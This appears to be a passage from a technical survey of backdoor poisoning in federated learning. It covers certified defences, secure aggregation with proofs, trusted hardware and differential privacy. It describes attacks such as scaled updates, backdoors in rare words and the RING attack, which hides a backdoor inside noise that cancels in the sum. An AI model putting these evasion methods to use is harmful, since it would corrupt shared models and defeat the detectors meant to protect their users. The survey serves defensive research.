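Each model also learns from little data. With 500 groups, the 60,000 MNIST training images average 120 per model. Hashing also makes the groups uneven, so about 68 of the 500 would be expected to receive no clients. More groups raise the number of attackers the vote can tolerate but lower accuracy when there is no attack. Without attackers, a single FedAvg model was more accurate than FLCert, although its certified accuracy is zero with even one malicious client. Against actual attacks by a few clients, training a single model generally did as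 well as FLCert or better.

In a small federation, dividing clients into groups removes most of the benefit of training together. Ten hospitals could form five groups of two, each training its own model. A vote among the five models would tolerate at most two malicious hospitals, and each model would learn from only two hospitals' patients.

The certificate holds only up to a set number of malicious clients, and one attacker who can register many fake clients can exceed any such limit. Cao and colleagues note that one powerful computer could simulate many phones. They hash user IDs because a client cannot change its ID after registration, but this does not stop an attacker from registering again. The server has to make identities hard to obtain, for example by checking that each belongs to a real device. It also has to recognise returning clients, which systems for phones often avoid for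 privacy reasons.

### CRFL: a promise about small triggers

*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) certifies a single federated model. After averaging the updates in each round, the server clips the global model, not the individual updates, to a maximum length $\rho$, then adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight. When training ends, the server makes 1,000 noisy copies of the final model. For each input, the prediction is the majority vote of these copies, but no prediction is given if the vote is too close.

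The proof follows two versions of training, one with clean data and one with the attackers' data. If the attackers changed their data only slightly, the two versions produce similar models, and the noise makes them hard to tell apart. The noisy copies then vote for the same label in both versions. With one attacker, the certificate holds if the change $\delta$ that the attacker makes to each poisoned example satisfies

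$$\lVert \delta \rVert < \frac{\sigma}{L\,a}\sqrt{\frac{-\ln\left(1 - (\sqrt{p_A} - \sqrt{p_B})^2\right)}{2C}}$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are bounds on the vote shares of the top two labels, and $L$ limits how fast the training gradient can change with the data. The attacker's strength $a$ is the product of its weight in the average, its scale factor, its number of training steps, its learning rate and the share of its examples that it poisons. $C$, which is at most 1, accounts for honest training after the attack.

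An example shows how small the permitted change is. With $\sigma = 0.01$ and $\rho = 15$, the settings Cao and colleagues used to test CRFL, $L$ is about 16 for the simple model in the original experiments. Suppose the attacker scales its update for full replacement, takes ten steps at a learning rate of 0.01 and poisons 20 of every 64 images. With vote shares of 0.7 and 0.1 and $C = 1$, the certificate then covers changes up to a length of 0.008. By comparison, turning one black pixel white is a change of length 1 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

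Xie and colleagues point out that $C$ shrinks as honest training continues, so in theory the model can eventually tolerate a trigger of any size. This needs a great deal of noise, because each later round multiplies $C$ by only $2\Phi(\rho/\sigma) - 1$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At $\rho/\sigma = 1{,}500$, as in the example, this factor is indistinguishable from 1. At a ratio of 4, another 1,000 rounds would increase the permitted change by only about 3%. In a digit classifier with 7,850 weights, the noise vector at that ratio would be about 22 times as long as the clipped weight vector.

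The guarantee also requires all the attackers to act in the same single round and train on clean data afterwards. Like FLIP's guarantee, it covers only simple models, because the proof assumes a convex loss, which rules out ordinary neural networks. The experiments used logistic regression, a model with one layer of weights. The value of $L$ in those experiments assumes that the attacker changes inputs but not labels, whereas most backdoor attacks change both.

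Cao and colleagues count CRFL's certified accuracy as zero once a single client is malicious because, they argue, such a client can change its data as much as it likes. Xie and colleagues note that voting requires hundreds of federated models, while CRFL keeps the usual training protocol and needs only one. But this advantage matters little if the certificate doesn't cover the triggers an attacker would actually use.

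In a 2024 test, Yang and colleagues ran their attack against CRFL on clothing images, CIFAR-10 and handwritten characters. CRFL could not certify any test image against a trigger longer than 0.0035. With pixel brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, that is less than changing one pixel by one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image. The certified length increased with the number of clients and decreased with longer training, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the attack lasting longer.

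### Certificates from differential privacy

Differential privacy at the level of clients limits how much any one client can affect the trained model. The purpose is to hide what a client's data contain, but the same limit applies to a malicious client. Training $M$ satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for any two sets of clients $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one client and any set of possible models $E$,

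$$\Pr[M(D) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in E] + \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is a small probability, not a trigger. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means one client has less effect. The server does the clipping and adds the noise itself, so malicious clients cannot opt out.

Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, turn this limit into a certificate. Let $F_A$ and $F_B$ be the model's confidence in its top two labels, averaged over all the random choices in training. If $\delta$ is zero, $k$ malicious clients can at worst divide $F_A$ by $e^{k\varepsilon}$ and multiply $F_B$ by the same factor. The top label therefore stays the same as long as

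$$k < \frac{1}{2\varepsilon} \ln \frac{F_A}{F_B}$$

The full formula adds a correction for $\delta$.

More noise makes $\varepsilon$ smaller, which raises this limit, but it also makes the model less confident, which lowers it. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.6$ and the model's confidence in the two labels is 0.95 and 0.05. The limit is 2.5, so the certificate covers two clients. If adding enough noise to halve $\varepsilon$ changes the confidence to 0.90 and 0.10, the limit rises to 3.7, and the certificate covers three. If halving $\varepsilon$ again leaves a confidence of 0.55 and 0.45, the limit is 0.7, and the certificate covers none.

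The experiments showed the same pattern. On a two-digit version of MNIST with 200 clients, Xie and colleagues could certify the most attackers, about four, at an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.63, and accuracy without an attack was 97%. At that $\varepsilon$, the correction for $\delta$ caps the limit at about 4.5 attackers, even for a perfectly confident model. The best $\varepsilon$ was about 0.15 for telling aeroplanes from birds in CIFAR-10 and 0.22 for judging whether tweets were positive. When clients' data differed more, the models were less confident and the certificates covered fewer attackers.

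More noise always strengthens a second guarantee, which limits how far malicious clients can reduce the attacker's loss on triggered inputs. This loss is high when the model does not give the attacker's label. Ignoring $\delta$, $k$ malicious clients cannot reduce the average loss below $e^{-k\varepsilon}$ times its value without an attack. At $\varepsilon = 0.63$, two clients cannot reduce it below 28% of that value. This guarantee addresses backdoors more directly than a certificate on ordinary test inputs does, but the loss could still fall far enough for the backdoor to work.

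The first certificate applies to the average confidence over many training runs, not to a single trained model. Xie and colleagues estimated this average from 1,000 models, each trained on the clients' data with fresh noise. Each run weakens the clients' privacy guarantee. By the simple rule of summing $\varepsilon$, 1,000 runs at 0.63 each add up to 630, which gives no meaningful protection. An operator who trains only one model keeps the privacy guarantee but has a poor estimate of the average that the certificate needs.

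Four malicious clients out of 200 is 2%, and the task had only two digits. FLCert-D tolerated 10% malicious clients on all ten digits, though it certified the correct answer for only 81% of images. Voting therefore gives the stronger guarantee against malicious clients when an operator can accept hundreds of models.

### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

Few new certificates for federated training seem to have appeared since 2025, and most of those still rely on a vote among groups. *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this approach to agents that learn by trial and error. Each group of agents learns its own policy for choosing actions, and the groups' policies vote on the next action when the possible actions form a short list. For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, the system takes the geometric median of the policies' choices.

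*CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) changes how the server forms the groups. If clients hold entirely different classes, for example some with only zeros and ones and others with only twos and threes, random groups may lack some classes altogether. Grouping similar clients is no better, because no model would learn to tell a one from a two.

In CARVY-FL, every client trains the same initial model for one pass through its data. The server clusters the updates to infer which clients hold similar data, and spreads each cluster across the groups. The groups' models should then agree more often, which gives the winning label a larger lead. Nakada and colleagues report that CARVY-FL tolerates nearly twice as many malicious clients as random grouping does. Cao and colleagues had found that the choice of random groups made little difference on MNIST, but their clients' data were less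 sharply divided.

The way CARVY-FL achieves this gain may weaken the proof. FLCert-D's formula assumes that a malicious client affects only one group, which is true when groups depend on fixed IDs. CARVY-FL groups clients by their first updates, so a malicious client could send a false update, change which groups the honest clients join, and alter several models at once. Nakada and colleagues address this influence on grouping only partly, through experiments with actual attacks.

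Research on centralised training has begun to cover the trigger as well as the poisoned data. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) certifies that a prediction stays the same when an attacker makes a limited number of changes to the training data and a small change to the test input. It combines noise added to the test input with either randomised training or a vote among models trained on separate parts of the data. Such a certificate could cover some optimised triggers that fool a clean model, if they are small enough. But a malicious client in a federation can poison all of its examples, so the limit on changed data would have to cover entire clients.

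## Secure aggregation and proofs about hidden updates

Most of the detectors and aggregation rules described so far need access to every client's update. But an update can reveal the client's training data, so designers of federated systems often hide individual updates from the server. This protects honest clients but also hides malicious updates. Cryptographers have tried to solve this problem by letting the server check updates it cannot read.

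### What an update reveals

In a simple case, a server can recover training data by division. Suppose a client trains for one step on a single example $x$, and the first layer of the network computes $Wx + b$. For each row $W_i$ of the weights,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i}\, x$$

where $L$ is the loss. If the gradient is 0.5 for $b_i$ and (0.10, 0.45) for $W_i$, dividing the second by the first gives the input, (0.2, 0.9).

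An update computed over many steps on many examples is harder to invert because it mixes their contributions. An attacker can still search for inputs whose gradients match the observed ones. *PRECAD* (Gu, Li and Xiong, 2021) cites attacks that recovered images with pixel-level accuracy. Lycklama and colleagues point out that a dishonest server can also alter the model it sends out so that clients' updates reveal more.

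### Masks that cancel in the sum

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the updates without seeing any one of them. In the standard protocol, every pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. Client $i$ sends

$$y_i = x_i + \sum_{j>i} r_{ij} - \sum_{j<i} r_{ji} \pmod q$$

where $x_i$ is its update, written as integers, and $r_{ij}$ is the mask it shares with client $j$. All arithmetic wraps around at $q$.

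Suppose clients A, B and C have one-number updates of 3, 5 and 2, and $q$ is 100. A and B share the mask 40, A and C share 71, and B and C share 15. A sends 3 + 40 + 71 = 114, which wraps to 14. B sends 5 − 40 + 15 = −20, which wraps to 80, and C sends 2 − 71 − 15 = −84, which wraps to 16. Each message alone looks random, but the three sum to 110, which wraps to 10, the true total.

If C loses its connection, the messages from A and B sum to 94, which still contains C's two masks. The clients prepare for this by dividing the information needed to rebuild their masks among themselves, so the survivors can help the server subtract 71 + 15 = 86 and get the correct total, 8. But if C's message then arrived late, the server could also remove the masks from that message and read C's update. To prevent this, each client also adds a private mask, and the others help the server remove either a client's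 shared masks or its private mask, but never both.

The sum can still leak information. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) describes two known weaknesses. If the server adds up different sets of clients in different rounds, it can compare the sums to learn about individuals. A malicious server can also send different models to different clients, for example so that only one client's update is large enough to noticeably affect the sum.

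### Which defences stop working

Suppose client A is malicious and multiplies its update by ten, from 3 to 30. It now sends 41 instead of 14, and the total rises from 10 to 37. The server may notice that the total is unusual, but it cannot tell which client caused this.

| What the server has to see | Defences | Under secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| Every update | Krum, Bulyan, median, trimmed mean, robust learning rate, FoolsGold, FLAME, FLTrust, AlignIns, FLDetector, FedMAST | Need extra cryptography or trusted hardware |
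| Every returned model, to test it | DeepSight, BackdoorIndicator | Same |
| The length of every update | Norm clipping by the server | Malicious clients can ignore the bound |
| Updates or models from particular clients | FedEraser, FedRecover, FedUP | Unavailable |
| Only the combined model | BaFFLe, CRFL, fine-tuning after training | Still work |
| Nothing beyond the sum | FLIP, FL-WBC | Still work, on honest clients |

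FLCert-D, which trains a separate model for each group of clients, can use secure aggregation within each group. With groups of about two clients, though, the sum of their updates hides very little about each one.

### Proving that a hidden update is small

A zero-knowledge proof lets a client prove to the server that a statement about secret numbers is true without revealing the numbers. Lycklama and colleagues' RoFL system requires every client to prove that its update stays within a norm bound. This restores the protection that clipping gives against scaled updates.

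The client first commits to each entry $w$ of its update by sending

$$(g^{w} h^{r},\; g^{r})$$

where $g$ and $h$ are public elements of a mathematical group and $r$ is the client's mask for that entry. The commitment hides $w$, but the client can't change $w$ afterwards. Multiplying the clients' commitments adds the numbers in the exponents, so the server obtains $g^{\sum w} h^{\sum r}$. The clients help it recover the total mask, $\sum r$, and it divides out the second factor. It can then find $\sum w$ by search, because the sum is a fairly small integer. The second half of each commitment lets the server check that the masks really add up to the claimed total.

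RoFL can limit either the largest entry of an update or the update's length. If every entry is at most $B$, an update with $\ell$ entries can still have a length of $B\sqrt{\ell}$. With 262,144 weights, $\sqrt{\ell}$ is 512, so a limit of 0.01 per entry allows a length of 5.12. To guarantee a length of at most 1, the server would have to limit entries to about 0.002, which could cut off the larger entries of honest updates. Limiting the length instead avoids this, but an attacker can then put all of the permitted change into a few weights.

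To prove a limit on the update's length, the client also commits to the square of every entry and proves that the squares add up to a small enough number. This proof needs a limit on each entry too, because the arithmetic wraps around. If it wrapped to zero at 101, an update with entries 10 and 1 would appear to have a squared length of zero, because 100 + 1 = 101.

The next table shows the cost of RoFL for a model with about 262,000 weights.

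| | Largest entry | Largest entry, random checks | Whole length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client time, fast machine | 154 s | 9 s | 157 s |
| Client time, slower machine | 477 s | – | 514 s |
| Server time per client | 19–20 s | 3 s | 19–20 s |
| Upload per client | 51 MB | About 51 MB | 75 MB |

The 75 MB upload is 72 times the size of the unprotected update. At 20 seconds per client, one such server would take over five hours per round to check 1,000 clients. Several machines can share the work, and the server can check one round's proofs while clients train in the next.

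The server can save work by checking only a random sample of entries, because it chooses the sample after the clients have committed to all of them. Lycklama and colleagues assume that a successful attack must exceed the limit in at least 0.5% of the entries. Detecting such an attack with only a one in 100 million chance of missing it takes about 3,700 checks. With the same number of checks, an attacker who exceeded the limit in only 0.05% of the entries would escape detection about 16% of the time. They argue that an attack on so few weights would have to be extremely sophisticated. However, the backdoors on rare words described earlier change only the weights of a few words, so the assumption is least safe for language models. Random checks also don't work for limiting the length of the whole update, since one unchecked entry could make the sum of squares wrap around.

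The relative overhead is smaller when ordinary training takes longer. In tests with 48 clients, random checks lengthened a round from 21 to 131 seconds for an image network with 273,000 weights, and from 881 to 1,114 seconds for a text model with 818,000 weights. Proving the whole length would take an estimated 2,250 seconds on the image network. Compressing the updates reduced this to 208 seconds, but accuracy was 82%, compared with 86% under ordinary secure aggregation.

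If the server sets the maximum update length based on the median, clients also have to report the lengths of their updates, which Lycklama and colleagues consider a marginal loss of privacy. A proof of length cannot show whether a short update contains a backdoor, so repeated attacks on rare inputs still succeed.

### Continuing when a client cheats

A malicious client can spoil the sum by sending inconsistent masks. If the server can only detect this and abandon the round, one client can repeatedly stop training. The table, based on Ma and colleagues' comparison, shows how different protocols handle this; $\ell$ is the number of weights, $n$ the number of clients and $C$ the size of a committee of helpers.

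| Protocol | Rounds of messages | Growth of data sent per client | After cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL | 6 | $\ell + \log n$ | Server may have to abort |
| ACORN-detect | 7 | $\ell + \log n$ | Server aborts |
| EIFFeL | 4 | $\ell n^2$ | Unclear |
| ACORN-robust | 9 to 13 with 500 to 2,000 clients | $\ell + \log^2 n$ | Server removes the cheater |
| Armadillo | 3 | $\ell + C$ | Server removes the cheater |

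In EIFFeL, each client splits its update into secret shares for all the other clients, who check it together. EIFFeL can enforce any rule about a single update, including rules more complex than a norm bound. With $\ell = 10{,}000$ weights and $n = 100$ clients, however, $\ell n^2$ is already 100 million. Ma and colleagues are inconsistent about what happens after cheating. They list EIFFeL in their table as finishing the sum, but write in their discussion of related work that it may abort.

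ACORN-detect uses much smaller proofs than RoFL. ACORN-robust adds a procedure in which the server and clients narrow down who cheated over several rounds of messages. Each extra round gives phones another chance to drop out. If a protocol tolerates losing 10% of clients in total, it can lose 3.3% per round over three rounds but only 1.1% per round over nine, so the server has to wait longer for slow phones.

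Armadillo needs only three rounds because the clients encrypt their updates under keys much shorter than the updates. Client $i$ sends

$$y_i = A s_i + e_i + \Delta x_i \pmod q$$

where $A$ is a public matrix, $s_i$ is a secret key of 256 numbers, $e_i$ is random noise, and $\Delta$ is a constant that keeps the update larger than the noise. Adding these messages gives

$$\sum y_i = A \sum s_i + \sum e_i + \Delta \sum x_i \pmod q$$

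The server therefore needs only the sum of the keys to decrypt the sum of the updates. Each client splits its key into shares for a committee of about 512 other clients. The members add up the shares they hold and send the totals to the server, which reconstructs $\sum s_i$, subtracts $A\sum s_i$ and rounds away the noise. Every client also proves that it encrypted and shared its key correctly and that its update's length and largest entry are within limits. The server leaves out any client whose proof fails.

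For about 16,000 weights, a client needed about 15 seconds of computation and sent 660 KB, and each additional client added about 15 milliseconds of server computation. In simulations with 1,000 clients, a full aggregation took 37 to 55 seconds, compared with at least 203 to 341 seconds for ACORN-robust. The ACORN-robust times are estimates because its designers had not implemented it.

These models are small. If processing time and upload size kept growing in proportion to the number of weights, a model with a million weights would take a client about 15 minutes on the same laptop processor and require an upload of more than 32 MB. Ma and colleagues exclude large language models from their design.

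Armadillo protects privacy only if the server follows the protocol and few enough committee members are corrupt. A dishonest server could trick a committee member into revealing the key to part of a client's message. RoFL and ACORN-detect claim privacy even against a dishonest server, but Ma and colleagues point out that neither has a formal proof of this privacy when clients must also prove properties of their updates.

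*OPA* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2024) reduces communication further, to one message per aggregation from each client and each committee member. It also describes proofs that clients behaved correctly. Like the other protocols, OPA still needs a rule for deciding which correctly submitted updates are dangerous.

### Splitting updates between servers

Two servers can together check an update that neither can read alone. The client splits each number in the update into two shares that add up to it and sends one share to each server. If the arithmetic wraps at 101, a client can split 7 into 60 and 48, which sum to 108 and wrap to 7. Either share alone looks random. Each server adds up the shares it receives from all clients, and adding the two totals gives the sum of the updates.

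Checking a length takes more work. If the shares are $a$ and $b$, the square is

$$(a+b)^2 = a^2 + 2ab + b^2$$

One server can calculate $a^2$ and the other $b^2$, but they have to run a joint protocol to obtain shares of $2ab$ without revealing $a$ or $b$. In PRECAD, the two servers use this kind of calculation to check that every client has clipped its update. They learn only the final sum, to which they add noise for privacy, and whether each update meets the bound. Gu and colleagues assume that both servers follow the protocol and do not share information with each other. They allow an attacker who wants to learn a client's data to control one server and other clients, but an attacker who wants to poison the model can control only clients. In ELSA, clients also split their updates between two servers, which then communicate to check them.

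In the private version of FLAME, two servers measure the angles between models, cluster the models and clip them, all on secret-shared data. Most of the computation goes into comparing pairs of models. With 100 clients there are 4,950 pairs, so a model with a million weights needs about five billion multiplications on secret-shared numbers. Like the original, the private version can reject honest clients and accept malicious ones.

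If the two servers combine their shares, they can read every update, so one company that runs both cannot credibly promise to keep the shares separate. Lycklama and colleagues learned from discussions with industry that organisations had struggled to set up independent servers, even with an outside non-profit. A federation of hospitals may find this easier, since two members could each run a server, provided that neither also attacks the model.

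### Trusted hardware

A server can run its checks inside an enclave, the kind of protected processor area that CrowdGuard uses on clients. The processor signs a fingerprint of the program, so a client can check which program will process its update before sending the key to decrypt it. The program can then decrypt every update inside the enclave and run any detector on it. This avoids slow calculations on encrypted numbers and allows detection rules too complicated for most proofs.

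Clients have to trust the chip's manufacturer, the program and the enclave's security. The server's operator may also learn something from the pattern of memory use or from the list of rejected clients, if the program outputs one. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) object in *ByzSFL* that relying on particular hardware limits where a system can run. An attack that fools a detector on ordinary hardware also fools the same detector in an enclave.

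In Google's confidential federated computation, a phone encrypts its data and attaches a policy listing the programs that may process it. A key service, which itself runs in protected hardware, releases the decryption key only to a program that matches the policy. Google publishes the code so that outsiders can inspect it. In 2025, Google reported using the system to find words missing from Gboard's vocabulary. This involved counting words rather than training a model, but the same approach could be used to run a backdoor detector during training.

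### Running robust rules inside proofs

ByzSFL combines FLTrust with encrypted updates. FLTrust weights each client by how closely the direction of its update matches that of a reference update computed from clean data. In ByzSFL, one server computes the reference update and sends it to the clients. Each client calculates its own trust score, rescales its update, multiplies it by the score, and encrypts the result. The client also proves that it did these steps correctly. A second server checks the proofs and adds up the encrypted updates, and the first server decrypts only the totals.

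The server with the clean data also holds the decryption key and creates the keys for the proof system. Anyone who keeps the secret random numbers used to create the proof keys can forge proofs, so clients have to trust this server to delete them. As in PRECAD, the two servers must not share information.

With 304,000 weights and two clients, a round took 166 seconds, including 76 for encryption, 78 for decryption and 8.4 for producing a proof. Each client uploaded 128 MB, of which the proof was 803 bytes. With 19,000 weights, checking the proofs of 128 clients took 47 seconds.

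Fan and colleagues report a surprisingly short proving time of 1.3 seconds for 19,000 weights, even though their proof also covers the trust score and the encryption. Lycklama and colleagues tested the same proof system, Groth16, on the simpler task of proving that 8,192 hidden entries were within a limit, and it took between 208 and 610 seconds. Different hardware is unlikely to explain the gap. Fan and colleagues also report that ByzSFL takes 38 seconds per round, compared with 122 to 131 for RoFL. The RoFL figures match those in the original RoFL paper, which were measured on other machines with 48 clients, so the comparison does not reliably show which system is faster.

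A valid proof shows that the client applied FLTrust's formula, but the client still chooses its update. An attacker can combine honest training with a backdoor, get a reasonable trust score, and produce a valid proof of that score.

*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) addresses a dishonest server that might drop honest updates or change the result. Clients publish commitments to their updates and send the updates themselves to the server, which can read them all. The server averages the updates, rejects those whose direction differs too much from the average, and combines the rest. It then publishes a proof that it followed these steps. Outsiders can check the proof without learning the updates or which clients the server rejected.

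The filter avoids division and square roots, which are expensive to prove. An update $w_i$ passes if its cosine similarity to the average $\bar w$ is at least a threshold $T$, which is equivalent to

$$\langle \bar w, w_i \rangle^2 \ge T^2\, \lVert \bar w \rVert^2\, \lVert w_i \rVert^2 \quad \text{and} \quad \langle \bar w, w_i \rangle \ge 0$$

The second condition is necessary because an update pointing the opposite way has the same squared similarity.

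The next table gives their estimated times for larger models. The optional check proves that clients prepared their commitments correctly, which matters if a client might collude with the server.

| Weights | Clients | Server's proof | Verification | Optional check: each client | Optional check: verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 108 s | 9 s | 16 s | 17 s |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 147 s | 86 s | 156 s | 168 s |
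| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,803 s | 842 s | 156 s | 1,682 s |

In tests with 10% to 40% malicious clients, accuracy was on average 2.7 percentage points below that of plain averaging without an attack. The ordinary median did almost as well, at 2.8 points below. The attacks flipped labels or were designed to reduce overall accuracy, so these results are only weak evidence about backdoors.

An update that passes the filter can still carry a backdoor. At the threshold of 0.903 used in the overhead tests, an accepted update's component perpendicular to the average can be 43% as long as the update itself. The server restores each accepted update to its original length before averaging, and the rule doesn't limit that length, so an attacker can scale up an update whose direction passes the filter.

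### What deployed systems use

Ma and colleagues, several of whom work at JPMorgan, describe a single server as the standard arrangement in industry and norm bounds as a widely adopted defence. These practices favour secure aggregation with masks, possibly with norm bounds applied by the clients' own software, over designs with two servers. Such bounds stop an attacker who can only change a client's data, but not one who can change its software. Large companies can also use trusted hardware for data from phones, as Google does in Gboard.

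Proofs about hidden updates are less mature. The RoFL, Armadillo and ByzSFL prototypes were tested on cloud servers and on desktop or laptop processors. For phones, the most practical design is probably a norm-bound proof on a small model, since an attacker who rarely takes part relies on scaling up its updates. Hospitals can do more computation. Lesaignoux and colleagues argue that minutes or hours of extra work may be acceptable in medical imaging, where collecting and preparing the scans takes much longer. But a malicious hospital can take part in every round with updates of ordinary length, so hospitals would need to prove that their updates satisfy a stronger rule than a norm bound.

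## Differential privacy as help and as cover

Secure aggregation hides each client's update, but the finished model can still reveal something about the training data. Differential privacy (DP) limits this with clipping and random noise, which can also weaken a backdoor. But Li and colleagues show in *Your Privacy My Cloak* that the noise can hide malicious updates from detectors. Whether DP helps or hinders depends on what it protects and who adds the noise.

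### Records, clients and who adds the noise

DP guarantees that two neighbouring data sets produce similar distributions of models. Neighbouring data sets differ by one example, such as one patient's scan, in record-level DP, and by everything one client holds in client-level DP. Client-level DP implies record-level DP with the same $\varepsilon$, but a record-level guarantee implies only a weak client-level one. If a record-level guarantee has $\varepsilon = 1$ and a malicious client poisons 100 records, the guarantee for all of them together has $\varepsilon = 100$, which is too weak to be meaningful.

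With local DP, clients add the noise before sending anything, so they need not trust the server with their exact updates. In the usual record-level version, a client clips the gradient of every example in a batch $B$ to length $C$ and sends or trains on

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{|B|}\left(\sum_{x \in B} \text{clip}_C\big(\nabla \ell(x)\big) + z\right)$$

where $z$ is normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$. With central DP, clients trust the server to add the noise. The usual client-level version follows the same steps as weak DP but with more noise: the server clips each update to length $S$ and adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma S$ to every weight of the sum.

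Client-level differential privacy (DP) bounds the influence of any one client, whatever it sends, and certificates based on it rely on this bound. After clipping, a malicious client can move the sum by at most $S$ in the direction of its backdoor, while the noise in that direction typically has size $\sigma S$. With $\sigma = 1$, the client's largest push equals the typical noise in a single round. If the client takes part in 100 rounds, its pushes can add up to $100S$, but the noise adds up to only about $10S$ because random errors partly cancel. The operator therefore needs more noise for longer training, and weak DP does not provide it.

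Record-level DP on the clients gives no such protection against an attacker who changes the software. In their record-level analysis, Xie and colleagues assume that even malicious clients follow the DP procedure, reasoning that clients often run a fixed program.

### Early measurements

In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro compared record-level local DP with client-level central DP. The server selected 24 of 2,400 clients per round for handwritten digits and ten of 100 for CIFAR-10. In every round, one of the selected clients was malicious. The trigger was a single white pixel on the digits and the colour red on CIFAR-10's cars.

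| Defence | Digits: ASR | Digits: accuracy | CIFAR-10: ASR | CIFAR-10: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 92% | 90% | 84% |
| Clipping alone (bound 3 on digits, 10 on CIFAR-10) | 7% | about 90% | 26% | unaffected |
| Local DP, $\varepsilon$ = 3 and 2.5 | 10% | 62% | 10% | 67% |
| Local DP, $\varepsilon$ = 7.5 and 7 | 47% | 82% | 43% | 79% |
| Central DP, $\varepsilon$ = 3 and 2.8 | 6% | 78% | 8% | 78% |
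| Central DP, $\varepsilon$ = 8 and 6 | 38% | 83% | 48% | 82% |

The values of $\varepsilon$ for local and central DP are not comparable, because one protects a record and the other a client. (The paper also gives 69% instead of 62% for accuracy on the digits in one place.)

Naseri and colleagues conclude that DP defends better than clipping or weak DP. On the digits, however, a clipping bound of 3 did almost as well as central DP and preserved about 12 more points of accuracy, so their results give little reason to add noise as a defense against backdoors. Their summary compares DP with a looser bound of 5, which left an ASR of 37%. The noise did protect privacy. In a separate test with four clients, local DP cut an attack's accuracy at guessing whether a record was in the training data from 91% to 53%, where chance is 50%. Clipping alone lowered the success of similar attacks by only about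 one point.

They also found that local DP could make the backdoor stronger if honest clients added noise and malicious ones did not. They explain that DP restricts which models an honest client can reach, so a client that ignores it can have more influence on the average.

### Adding the noise or skipping it

Skipping the noise has a disadvantage for the attacker if the server also runs a detector. Li and colleagues tested this with clients adding record-level DP. In each round, 30 of 120 clients took part, six of them malicious. The table gives results on handwritten digits with uneven data and $\varepsilon = 1$. Each pair in brackets gives the percentages of malicious and honest updates that the server kept.

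| Malicious clients | No detector: ASR | DeepSight: ASR | FLAME: ASR | Multi-Krum: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the required noise | 77.3% | 83.5% (100, 100) | 65.2% (41, 56) | 41.9% (41, 56) |
| Skip the noise | 99.7% | 13.3% (4, 100) | 12.8% (2, 66) | 100.0% (98, 42) |
| Use RING | 99.5% | 99.3% (100, 100) | 99.9% (94, 43) | 99.9% (98, 42) |

Attackers who added differential privacy noise to their updates had a weaker backdoor, but DeepSight could not tell their updates from honest ones and FLAME did little better. Noise hides similarity between updates because it points in a random direction for each client. Two identical malicious updates of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 1. If each client adds noise of length 10, the similarity falls to about 0.01, close to that of two unrelated updates.

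The malicious updates stood out because they lacked the noise, and DeepSight and FLAME removed nearly all of them. Multi-Krum kept the malicious updates and rejected most of the honest ones, probably because updates without noise lie closer to one another and to the centre, which lowers their scores.

In some tests in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2025), keeping the privacy noise also made attacks on overall accuracy weaker without robust aggregation but stronger against Multi-Krum. With two of 20 clients malicious and no robust aggregation, attackers who kept the noise raised a CIFAR-10 model's error from 36.8% to 60.6%, while those who skipped it raised the error to 90.0%, no better than guessing. With Multi-Krum and three malicious clients on clothing images, skipping the noise had almost no effect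 (22.5% error, compared with 22.4% without an attack), but keeping it raised the error to 30.6%. In a second protocol, the difference was only about one percentage point.

Wang, Tong and colleagues also designed attackers who intercept the honest clients' noisy updates and tailor their own to the server's aggregation rule. When the server used Multi-Krum and 15% of clients were malicious, the attack raised the error above 60% in the two protocols that add noise to gradients. These protocols gave weak privacy, with $\varepsilon$ at 13 for the simpler image sets and 85 for CIFAR-10.

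### RING: noise that cancels in the sum

In Li and colleagues' RING attack, malicious clients replace the required noise with coordinated disturbances that each look like ordinary privacy noise but add up to zero. A detector that inspects one update at a time finds little unusual, but the average contains the backdoor at nearly full strength. The attackers do not need to know which detector the server uses, but they must communicate and take part in the same round.

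With a fifth of the clients malicious, RING reached an average attack success rate of 90.3% across four data sets and six defences (DeepSight, Multi-Krum, FLAME, FLShield, FreqFed and MESAS). Attackers who added the required noise averaged 57.5%, and those who skipped it averaged 51.9%. The privacy budget $\varepsilon$ was 5 for handwritten digits and tweets, and 20 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Under the formal guarantee at $\varepsilon = 20$, one record can change the probability of producing a given model by a factor of up to about 485 million.

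The evidence is strongest on the digits, where models still reached about 90% accuracy at $\varepsilon = 5$. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was only about 27% without a detector, and on the tweets, which have two classes, it was mostly between 55% and 65%. A high ASR on a model that has barely learned its task is weak evidence about a system anyone would deploy. On the tweets, the simpler attacks also worked against most defences.

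RING depends on how much noise honest clients add. When Li and colleagues raised $\varepsilon$ to 10 on the digits, the ASR fell to 10–15% under Multi-Krum, FLAME and FreqFed, because there was less noise to imitate. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ there was plenty of noise, but accuracy fell to 11–22%.

The attack's success also depends on how many attackers the server selects together. With two per round, their disturbances were exact opposites, and MESAS held the ASR on digits to 3.9%. With four, the ASR was 93.5%. In the main tests, the server selected clients in a fixed order. When it selected them at random, the ASR stayed above 97% if 20% of clients were malicious but ranged from 21% to 85% if 5% were. If 0.01% of phones were malicious and the server selected 1,000 per round, it would select two or more attackers in only about one round in 200.

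### What the countermeasures cost

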